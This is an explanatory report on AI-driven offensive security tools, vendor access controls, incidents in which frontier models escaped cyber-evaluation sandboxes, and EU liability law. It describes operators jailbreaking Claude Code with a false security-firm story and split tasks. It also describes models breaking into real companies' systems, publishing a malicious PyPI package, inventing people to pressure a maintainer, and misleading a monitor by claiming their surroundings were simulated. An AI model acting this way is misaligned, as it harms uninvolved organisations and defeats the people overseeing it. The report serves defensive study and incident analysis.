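CyberStrikeAI is the only one of the three with a documented link to an attack. A Chinese developer who uses the name Ed1s0nZ put it on GitHub in November 2025, describing it as a security testing platform that combines more than 100 tools. Early in 2026, Amazon's security researchers discovered a campaign against Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls. According to NopalCyber, a Russian-speaking criminal seeking money got into over 600 devices in more than 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. The Hacker News (2026) reports that he used commercial AI services, including Claude and DeepSeek.

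Amazon shared an address from the campaign with the security company Team Cymru. *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*, the company's report, says that a server at this address identified itself as running CyberStrikeAI and had exchanged traffic with a FortiGate device. The attacker therefore very probably had the tool installed on a machine he used in the campaign. The traffic doesn't show that CyberStrikeAI broke into any of the 600 devices, and he could have used his own scripts for that.

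Team Cymru found 21 addresses running CyberStrikeAI between 20 January and 26 February, and sees this as a sign of growing use by attackers. It connects only one of them to an attack, and the others may belong to testers, students or people trying out a new program. Sixteen of the 21 were in China, Singapore or Hong Kong, and the one from Amazon was in Switzerland.

Team Cymru also suspects that the developer, Ed1s0nZ, has ties to the Chinese state. Ed1s0nZ had submitted CyberStrikeAI to a project run by Knownsec, a company that reportedly works for Chinese intelligence and the military. The developer's profile had also listed an award from a vulnerability database that Chinese intelligence oversees, but Ed1s0nZ later removed it. These facts bear on the developer's possible motives, but they don't show that a state group used the tool. The only attacker known to have had it was apparently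 a Russian-speaking criminal.

### A false client, described in words

A language model, unlike a port scanner, can ask users whether they have permission. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign whose operators were prepared to claim that they did. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

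Claude's training should have led it to refuse to help with the attack, but the operators told it that they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was helping with defensive tests. They also split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate, so that Claude did not see the whole plan. Most of the programs they connected to Claude were ordinary open-source testing tools.

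Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. The operators mainly chose targets and approved important steps, such as moving from scouting a network to breaking into it. Approval prompts couldn't protect the victims, because the attackers gave the approval. Claude's errors slowed the operators down, because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, and they had to check its results.

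Anthropic has records of what the operators typed, so it is a good source on their cover story. It is a weaker source on their identity because its report names no victims and includes no technical traces that outsiders could use to check the attribution.

The false story worked because an honest tester would have written much the same thing. A little algebra shows what a better proof would need. Suppose a share t of honest testers can supply some piece of evidence, and a share c of intruders can supply it too. Receiving it multiplies the odds that a user is honest by

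t/c.

Honest testers and intruders can both type that they work for a security firm, so the claim hardly changes the odds that a user is an honest tester. If a company instead required a certificate that 80% of honest testers and 5% of intruders could produce (invented figures), presenting it would raise those odds sixteenfold, but the company would turn away one honest tester in five.

The sustained attack triggered Anthropic's detection systems because Claude was making thousands of requests, often several a second. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them and warned affected organisations. It later improved its automatic filters for cyberattacks, but such misuse continued. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations between December 2025 and August 2026, including, according to CyberScoop, a Russian-aligned espionage campaign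 against more than 20 organisations.

### Licence terms

The easiest way to limit a security testing tool to its intended purpose is to write that purpose into the licence, for example by requiring the target's consent. This is unlikely to deter someone willing to break into computers without consent, which is already a crime. Most open-source licences can't include such limits, because the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source excludes licences that forbid use in a particular field. Some AI developers have instead used licences that list banned uses, as the research collaboration BigScience did for its language model BLOOM in 2022.

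Licences are more useful after harm has occurred, when they can give the maker a legal claim. Microsoft and Fortra's case against the pirated copies of Cobalt Strike included copyright claims, which they could make because the criminals had no right to the software. The developer of a tool under an ordinary open-source licence couldn't make the same claims, because the licence lets anyone copy it, including criminals.

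OpenAI's contract for companies that want its less restricted cyber models goes further than a typical licence. The version OpenAI was using in August 2026 allows only authorised security work, forbids attacks on live systems without permission, and bars customers from sharing their access. A customer who breaks these rules must cover what OpenAI owes to third parties as a result, with no upper limit. The threat is serious for an established security firm, but an intruder who applied under a false name could ignore it. (Courts may also hold a maker liable for misuse it could have foreseen.)

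### Vetting customers and tying access to identity

Fortra's vetting couldn't stop piracy, but a model that runs on its developer's servers is harder to copy. The developer can also check who is using the model, monitor what they do and cut off their access. OpenAI and Anthropic have both built access programmes based on these controls.

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with an automated identity check and later added more levels of verification, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It now calls the programme Daybreak Access. Anthropic began the more selective Project Glasswing in April. It gave its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview model to eleven large partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to Anthropic's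 *Project Glasswing* (2026). In October, Anthropic expanded a separate scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, to three tiers and moved the Glasswing members to the highest.

The tiers at the end of 2026 are as follows.

| Company and tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work with general models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations | Advanced vulnerability research and authorised testing with specialised models |
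| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration tests and developing attack tools |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |

Access makes a large difference to what a model will do. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test with requests for advanced attack techniques. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them normally and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which the company offers through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. In the highest tier, then, the model refuses almost nothing of this kind, and preventing misuse depends on having admitted the right people and on watching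 what they do. (Developers also remove such safeguards to measure how well a model can attack.)

Both companies therefore check users more closely than a software seller would. Individual members of OpenAI's programme show government identification, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They must also have a physical security key, which makes stolen passwords less useful. OpenAI's newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs separate approval and accepts requests only from network addresses registered in advance. By November 2026, a technical fault in OpenAI's verification process had led the company to withdraw Daybreak Blue from some individual accounts and ask their owners to verify again.

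Knowing who the user is does not establish that the target has agreed to be tested. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) comes closest to addressing this. A company's own red team, the staff who attack its systems to test them, must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The list of application documents includes no such requirement for testing firms, which attack other people's systems. These firms must show professional credentials and get a second approval before using the programme for clients. The red team's confirmation is only a statement, but it comes from an organisation that Anthropic has identified and can remove, whereas the spies lost nothing by claiming to work for a security firm.

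OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". An employee of an approved firm could attack a competitor. People who fail the checks can instead use models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's, which Villager was built to work with.

The checks also affect honest users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have had high refusal rates from the leading models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview. Anthropic is more cautious with applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and it reviews every application for the top tier with the US government.

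A security team that builds its work around a model can also lose access suddenly, through no fault of its own. On 12 June 2026, the White House ordered that no foreign national should use Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, and the company paused both for everyone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

### Limits inside the tool

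A tool can also restrict its own targets. OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to list the systems and actions they have authorised, and to enforce the list with permission settings in Codex. Default settings in OpenAI's apps also steer customers towards Codex's automatic check on risky actions.

A list of permitted addresses can keep a security testing agent from attacking the wrong target by accident. Without one, an agent that follows a link from the client's network to a supplier's may start attacking a company that never agreed to a test. The list doesn't prevent deliberate misuse, because the user writes it and an intruder can enter the victim's address.

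The list of permitted targets would be more useful if someone in control of each target had to confirm it. Some online services that scan websites for weaknesses ask the customer to place a code on the site first, which is easy for the owner and hard for an outsider. A hosted testing agent could require the same. This check wouldn't work in every case, because a person who can edit a website may not have the authority to approve an attack on it, and many machines inside a company's network have no public page on which to place a code. For an ordinary test of public websites, though, it would provide evidence that the user controls the site, so the agent wouldn't have to rely on the user's word.

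An intruder can delete any permission check from open-source software. This takes only modest skill, and a coding agent could probably do it for him. The check would still protect honest testers, and deleting it would make it harder for the intruder to claim later that the attack was a mistake.

### The case for open tools

Many defenders want testing tools to remain open to everyone. A company learns most about its defences by testing them with what a real attacker would use, and many charities, schools and small firms can't afford commercial products. Defenders can also study an open tool's code to learn how to recognise the tool. Team Cymru could find CyberStrikeAI servers because the program identifies itself to anyone who connects. If only approved users had good tools, two American companies would largely decide who could defend themselves.

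Defenders of such tools also argue that criminals will have them anyway. The espionage campaign gives this some support, since a well-funded state group relied mostly on programs that anyone can download. But Anthropic found that the group's own development work went mainly into connecting those programs to a model, and HexStrike AI, Villager and CyberStrikeAI provide that connection ready-made. Less skilled criminals may not be able to build it themselves, as a state group can. The National Crime Agency makes a similar point about Cobalt Strike's training materials.

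Defenders benefit from tools that find flaws faster only if they can repair those flaws in time. By May 2026, the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, and Anthropic reported that verifying, disclosing and patching them had become slower than finding them. An attacker needs only one unpatched vulnerability. This is a reason to give the fastest tools first to the people who maintain important software, as Glasswing did, but a weaker reason to restrict older tools, whose methods defenders have had years to study.

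There is not yet enough evidence to show that publishing the three agent-driven tools has done more harm than good. In the best documented case, the FortiGate campaign, the attacker got in through management pages that owners had left open to the internet with weak passwords, and he used no flaw in Fortinet's software. Requiring a second login step on those pages would have blocked that route, whichever tool he used.

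## Cyber evaluations run without safeguards on connected machines

Before releasing a new model, AI developers also have it attack practice targets to find out what it can do. These tests harm nobody as long as the model can't reach machines outside the practice network. In 2026 several models could reach outside machines, and they broke into the systems of companies that had nothing to do with the tests.

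### Why testers remove the safeguards

The usual test is a capture-the-flag challenge. The testers hide a piece of text, the flag, on a machine in a simulated network and tell the model to break in and retrieve it. They don't prescribe a method, because part of what they want to measure is whether the model can find one. Anthropic has run such tests since February 2025, when it gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 a set of 40 challenges.

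Anthropic's generally available models come with classifiers, separate programs that scan the model's input and output and block prohibited hacking. Cyber evaluations run without them because they would leave little to measure. When Anthropic later ran three versions of the classifiers on records of three tests, each version triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions describe an attack. Someone who stole the model or got past the classifiers could use its full ability, so developers want to measure it. The models in these tests still had their safety training, but a capture-the-flag challenge is a legitimate request to attack something.

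Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, states that running cyber evaluations without safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Outsiders are safe if the model cannot reach them, and with the classifiers off, little else protects them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, adds that cyber tests favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times.

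### Four incidents in seven runs

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, built the environment for all four of Anthropic's incidents. In its prompts, Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but set no limits on where it could look for the flag. In fact, a misconfiguration had left a route to the internet open. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies.

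| Model | Runs | Why it went outside | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | It had accidentally cut off its own target | Took control of an outsider's machine, changed its settings and read one person's personal information |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | The fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company | Took passwords and reached several hundred rows of customer data, and in one run deleted a user's account |
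| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | It tried to reach its target through a Python package on PyPI | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, then used one security company's credentials to enter its database |
| Internal research model | 1 | The test environment shut its target down after 24 hours | Broke into one company's systems and downloaded files |

Anthropic judged in July that Opus 4.7 had done the most serious damage, but the company worries more about the behaviour of Mythos 5, which spent most of a long session looking for a way to open a PyPI account and at one point tried to get money to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies, which install new packages to check them for malware. An ordinary developer who installed it in that hour would have run the same hidden code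 without a security company's precautions.

The Opus 4.6 case is the least worrying of the four. The model recognised that its task had become impossible and used the command for ending the run, but a fault in Anthropic's test software stopped the command from working. It tried to end the run seven more times. Between attempts, it kept looking for the flag and got into a stranger's machine.

### Finding seven runs among millions

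Anthropic began looking for these incidents on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed one of its own on 21 July. It examined 141,006 runs in which Claude might have had internet access and found three incidents within a day. The first two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything.

The AI agent that did the earlier search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found the fourth incident in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It then widened the search to about 481 million records, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

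That result is reassuring but not conclusive, because the reviewer was a Claude model reading what other Claude models had written. In a separate test, another of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident. Mythos 5 had written that everything around it was simulated, and this misled the monitor. When the researchers removed that reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half of the actions.

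The July search found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Before the incidents, Anthropic usually reviewed only a sample of its test records. Reviewers who read a random tenth of those runs would have a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of seeing at least one of the six, and reviewers who read a hundredth would have a 6% chance. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives a similar rate, fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, and notes that the trouble usually began hundreds of steps into a run. Ordinary security monitors help little, because nearly everything a model does in a hacking test looks like an attack.

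### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been told that there was no internet access, so they took the real systems they found, "arguably reasonably", for part of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the internal research model, the newest of the three then known, stopped on its own once it recognised that it had broken into a real company.

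By 31 August Anthropic also blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In its full assessment of 9 September, it calls these faults biased reasoning and recklessness. It also says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were. It still calls the open connection the proximate cause and thinks a sealed environment would have prevented all four incidents.

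Some of the evidence for bias comes from a test in which researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each response it had received from the systems it touched, without the rest of the record. The copies judged that 79% of these responses came from real systems, while Mythos 5 had clearly treated about 1% as signs of the real internet during the incident. For the internal research model, over the stretch where it was debating whether it was on the real internet, the figures were 66% and 31%.

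Some of that gap would be expected even from an unbiased reader, because the copies had not been told there was no internet, and a reasonable person gives weight to what the organisers say. The reasons Mythos 5 gave are harder to excuse. Early on, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was the correct year.

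Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It correctly identified the company as real but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. When researchers asked who had authorised the attack, it admitted every time that nobody had, but in reruns of the key moments it raised the question of permission unprompted only 1.5% of the time.

### Rerunning the incidents with the evidence changed

Anthropic's researchers used resampling to find out what would have stopped the models. They cut off the record of an incident at a chosen step, changed something in it, let the model proceed from there many times, and counted how often it continued the attack.

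| Model | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that its surroundings were real | It acknowledged this far more often (88% against 11%) but went on about as often (roughly 45%) |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating that the host was on the public internet | It never used the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated one |
| Opus 4.7 | Added proof that the company had existed for years | It still engaged with the company in 67% of runs, against 69% before |
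| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice forbidding access | It engaged in 23%, nearly always only to read |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a firm prohibition from the operator | It stopped in every run |
| Internal research model | Nothing, from the point where it had originally stopped | It stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of runs |
| Internal research model | Allowed it to quit a broken task without penalty | It quit every time, within four steps of finding its target gone |

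The 5.5% figure weakens the case for the optimism expressed in July. The newest model did stop, but on most reruns it would have taken at least ten more actions. It would probably have stopped eventually if each decision is fairly independent of the last, but it might not have if the decisions are closely linked, and Anthropic doesn't know which is the case.

The table also shows that different information would have helped each model. Evidence that the target was real did not change the behaviour of Opus 4.7, which had already identified it as real, while a notice about permission cut its attacks by two thirds. Only an explicit statement worked for Mythos 5; hints were not enough. The experiments are limited because another Claude model invented the responses of the outside systems, and because the edited records already contained many steps of the model's own behaviour, which it may have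 just continued. Other language models did most of the grading, so comparisons between conditions are more reliable than any single percentage.

### An incident with the internet left open on purpose

All of Anthropic's incidents began with a false statement about the network, so we can't tell from them how the models would have behaved without it. A case at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, comes closer to showing this. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download the tools a human attacker would use. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, both this and switching off the developers' classifiers were standard in its cyber testing.

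On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI had run a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, and in ten of those runs an agent had acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate with agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases human vigilance, rather than any technical barrier, prevented it.

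Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the share for Mythos 5 alone as nine of 43 runs, or 21%. That is far higher than one in 23,500, but the two rates measure different things. In most of the runs in Anthropic's July search, the model could reach its target and win without leaving the practice network. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed.

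AISI doesn't think the faulty prompts fully explain the behaviour, since some agents acted this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. No one had forbidden the agents to deceive people. AISI had assumed that models with safety training would use the connection for tools and leave outsiders alone. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Mythos 5 attacked outsiders even where its internet access was intentional, which supports Anthropic's September explanation over its July one.

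### Replicating the behaviour

Anthropic then built simulated versions of the incidents, including AISI's, to see how often its models would behave this way. Each challenge could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. A language model acting as an automated auditor simulated the internet and everyone on it. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting malicious code or breaking into an outsider's system.

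| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic presents as improvements, did better here than Mythos 5 but worse than two older models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, versions of which had also caused incidents. The table is better evidence that Mythos 5 was unusually bad than that newer models are steadily getting safer.

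A second test used programming tasks that a model could finish only by leaving its sandbox, and the trend was clearer. Mythos 5 tried to leave in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the worst model in this test too, although Sonnet 4.6 has a higher rate in its chart, at 70%.

Anthropic warns against taking the absolute rates literally. The auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often an impossible task with unclear limits comes up in ordinary use. Every model that did serious harm had also correctly said beforehand that the environment, or at least the people in it, was fake. A model that attacks only what it correctly identifies as fake may be harmless in the real world.

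AISI's researchers are less willing to accept this excuse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran their own simulated replications for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and asked the model directly about the people it was targeting. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even when it answered that doing so would harm real people, and its arguments that the people were simulated were often invalid. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though to a lesser degree. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to count harmful behaviour as evidence of a fault even when the model says it is in a simulation. The PyPI incident supports this advice, because there the same argument led to real harm.

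According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic also disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. If awareness is the reason, the lower rates may not hold when a model thinks it isn't being tested.

### Who was responsible

Irregular accepts the blame for the name. Its engineers normally check that a fictional company doesn't share its name with a real one, but this time they missed a little-known website. Irregular also acknowledges that it unintentionally left internet access available. But it argues that the episode shows nothing notable about any model's behaviour, since the website lacked basic protections and most advanced models could have broken in. Anthropic's September findings, however, concern whether models choose to break in,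 not whether they can.

The two companies also disagree about how much went wrong. Irregular traces the issue to a single scenario and treats every later disclosure as part of it. Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents, and another challenge for the fourth. Irregular may mean that all of them involved the same open connection, but the shared name can't explain what Mythos 5 did on PyPI.

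Irregular says the incident affected a few of its customers, which fits The Next Web's description, "three breaches, three labs, one vendor", in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta confirmed an incident of its own. The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) describes Google's incident.

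Anthropic wrote in July that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a promise about repairs, not an admission of sole fault. Anthropic wrote in the same post that both companies could have checked the connections beforehand and monitored the runs live. Still, Anthropic had more chances than Irregular to prevent the harm. It chose to remove the classifiers, wrote the false statement about the internet, set no limits on the search for the flag, and supplied the quit command that failed.

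Anthropic, which also trained the models, had made two versions of Mythos 5. It trained one partly on deliberately impossible tasks and rewarded the model for accepting failure. Anthropic chose the other version because staff found it much more usable and its slightly worse scores on alignment tests were within the normal variation. It now calls leaving those tasks out "a mistake stemming from imperfect information". In a later experiment, a version trained with a wider set of such tasks had a median score of 2 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4 for the version Anthropic chose.

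Blaming the model doesn't relieve anyone of responsibility, because a model can't pay compensation or change its procedures, and the company that trained it can. The July explanation put the main fault in an environment that two companies shared, while the September explanation added a fault in something only Anthropic had made. The revised account is more credible because it increased Anthropic's own share of the blame.

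Most of this evidence still comes from the parties involved. Anthropic has signed an agreement that gives METR wide access to records and staff for at least eight weeks, but METR does not appear to have published any findings on the four incidents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, covers a different document and draws only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could veto its publication but made no redactions.

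noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* summarises METR's completed investigation of OpenAI's case, in which models escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw and got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Investigators spent six unpaid days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, which is a warning to anyone who searches such records for misconduct. Anthropic reports no attempt by its own models to hide evidence.

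### Which controls enforce isolation

Anthropic paused its cyber tests after the incidents and resumed them with new rules. It has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to adopt the same rules. Some of these rules prevent the model from reaching outsiders, while others are only instructions that it should not do so.

| Control | If someone leaves a connection open | Kind |
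|---|---|---|
| Partners commit to a list of practices | Nothing happens unless the partner follows the list | Restates the assumption |
| The prompt forbids the model to use the internet | The model may or may not obey | Restates it, to the model |
| Testers verify the isolation before every evaluation | They learn of the mistake before the run starts | Checks it |
| The sandbox blocks all outside traffic except to the model itself | The mistake requires someone to remove the block | Enforces it |
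| A live monitor blocks out-of-scope actions and ends the run | The run stops if the monitor recognises the problem | Enforces it, imperfectly |

Anthropic now wants prompts to phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). This is better because an instruction still applies if a connection is open by mistake. A claim would then be false and give the model a reason to misread what it finds.

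But the effect of an instruction fades quickly. In the resampling experiments, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the task's scope was the last thing it had read. That fell to 55% when it had taken one step of its own since the reminder, and to 40% after three steps. Some of these sessions ran to nearly two thousand steps, so an instruction at the start can't be the main protection.

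Checking the isolation before each run addresses the mistake that Anthropic and Irregular made. The check has to cover the machine the model starts on and every machine it might take over, because the internal research model reached the internet through its targets. Anthropic also asks partners to have the model try to break out beforehand, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox. Partners must also confirm that each challenge is solvable, which removes one common reason for a model to look elsewhere. A working quit command would be easy to add, and two of the four models would apparently have used it.

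Anthropic's live monitor blocks an action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. The company reports that its new monitors reliably catch the behaviour from the incidents, but this is a modest test because the monitors were built in response to those incidents. The automatic check in Claude Code, designed for other purposes, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, whose session looked much like an ordinary exercise.

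AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports similar changes: tighter network controls, monitoring during each run and a review of how AISI designs evaluations. AISI could then resume most of its work. Testers must now justify internet access for each evaluation instead of getting it by default. Later that month, AISI (2026) wrote that an evaluation environment must prevent harm whether or not the models in it behave as expected.

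Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet and a model without it may look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic allows exceptions to full isolation if it can work out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. In those tests, the safety of outsiders depends on how well the monitoring works. Sealed tests also benefit from monitoring because, as OpenAI's case shows, isolation can fail.

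The requirements on partners are the weakest part, because a partner could commit to checking a connection and then not do it. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) isn't meant to make such practices compulsory for developers either. Anthropic could enforce at least one of the requirements itself. An outside tester reaches an unreleased Claude model through Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic could refuse to start a session until a small program on the tester's machines had tried and failed to contact an outside address.

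## How the law divides responsibility between maker and deployer

Two kinds of law apply when a tool harms someone outside its intended setting. Safety regulation sets out what companies must do before anyone is hurt, and liability law determines who pays afterwards. The main European Union texts are the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and the Product Liability Directive. The two Acts bind companies directly, while the Directive works through national laws that each member state must pass. In the United States, judges have made most product liability law, and it differs between states.

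Much of this law is so new that large parts of it do not yet apply in early December 2026.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| California's AB 316, on blaming the AI | 1 January 2026 |
| AI Act: telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: manufacturers' reports of exploited flaws | 11 September 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive | Products marketed after 8 December 2026 |
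| AI Act: high-risk uses such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: secure defaults and most other duties | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The AI Act calls the maker of an AI system its "provider". A "deployer" is anyone who uses the system under their own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. So someone who runs an assistant only for her private life has no duties as a deployer.

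A system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use". The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, lists instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation as the places where a provider specifies this. OpenClaw's limit of one trust boundary per gateway would be a condition of use. But an advertisement showing an agent at work in a busy public chat would also help specify the intended purpose, and the definition doesn't settle which prevails.

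Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Providers write their own statement of intended purpose, but they can't decide what misuse is foreseeable. Publishing a warning against a particular mistake shows that the provider foresaw it.

The distinction matters most for "high-risk" systems. These include AI that performs a safety function in regulated products such as medical devices, and AI used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Article 9 of the Act requires their providers to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Providers must first reduce those risks by design as far as is technically feasible, and can't just warn deployers instead. They must then add controls for the remaining risks and inform deployers about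 them.

Few agents are likely to be high-risk. In its FAQ on the Act, the European Commission treats agents like other AI systems. It repeats an estimate, made when it proposed the Act, that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

### When a deployer takes on the provider's duties

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, which includes the 2026 amendments, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

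- puts its own name or trademark on a system that is already high-risk
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

A deployer can become a provider under the EU AI Act by changing a system's purpose to a high-risk one, even if it leaves the software unchanged. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with its Copilot assistant, but someone at a company uses it to screen CVs anyway. The company would then have a provider's obligations, including a risk management system, technical documentation and a formal assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, calls these provisions a "massive time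 bomb" because companies could become providers without realising it.

However, the rule covers only some repurposing. If a shop moves a personal AI assistant from one employee's laptop to a chat window open to a million customers, the users, network and purpose all change. But ordinary customer service is not a high-risk use, so Article 25 does not make the shop a provider.

The test is also hard to apply to agents. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, notes that the intended purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be harder to identify. A maker that advertises an agent as able to do any office task has arguably intended it for CV screening too. The deployer would then not have changed the agent's purpose by using it to screen CVs, and the maker might have been the provider of a high-risk system from the start.

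Once a deployer takes over as the provider of a system, the original provider no longer has that role but must help the new provider. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The regulation also makes a breach of this duty punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for large companies.

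The original provider avoids the duty to help if it has "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the documentation can therefore protect the maker even if no deployer reads it. (Taken literally, the exception cancels the whole paragraph, including the part that releases the original provider. Its closing words mention only the duty to cooperate and hand over documents, so the legislators probably meant no more than that.)

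### What deployers owe, and the new timetable

A company that uses a high-risk system for its intended purpose has lighter duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must take steps to follow the provider's instructions for use, assign oversight to competent people with real authority, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the company has reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed, it must stop using it and inform the authorities and the provider or distributor.

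The Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the intended-use documentation. If the instructions for a recruitment agent restricted it to a private network, a company that opened it to the internet would be breaking the law. The Act does not make the same instruction binding for agents that are not high-risk.

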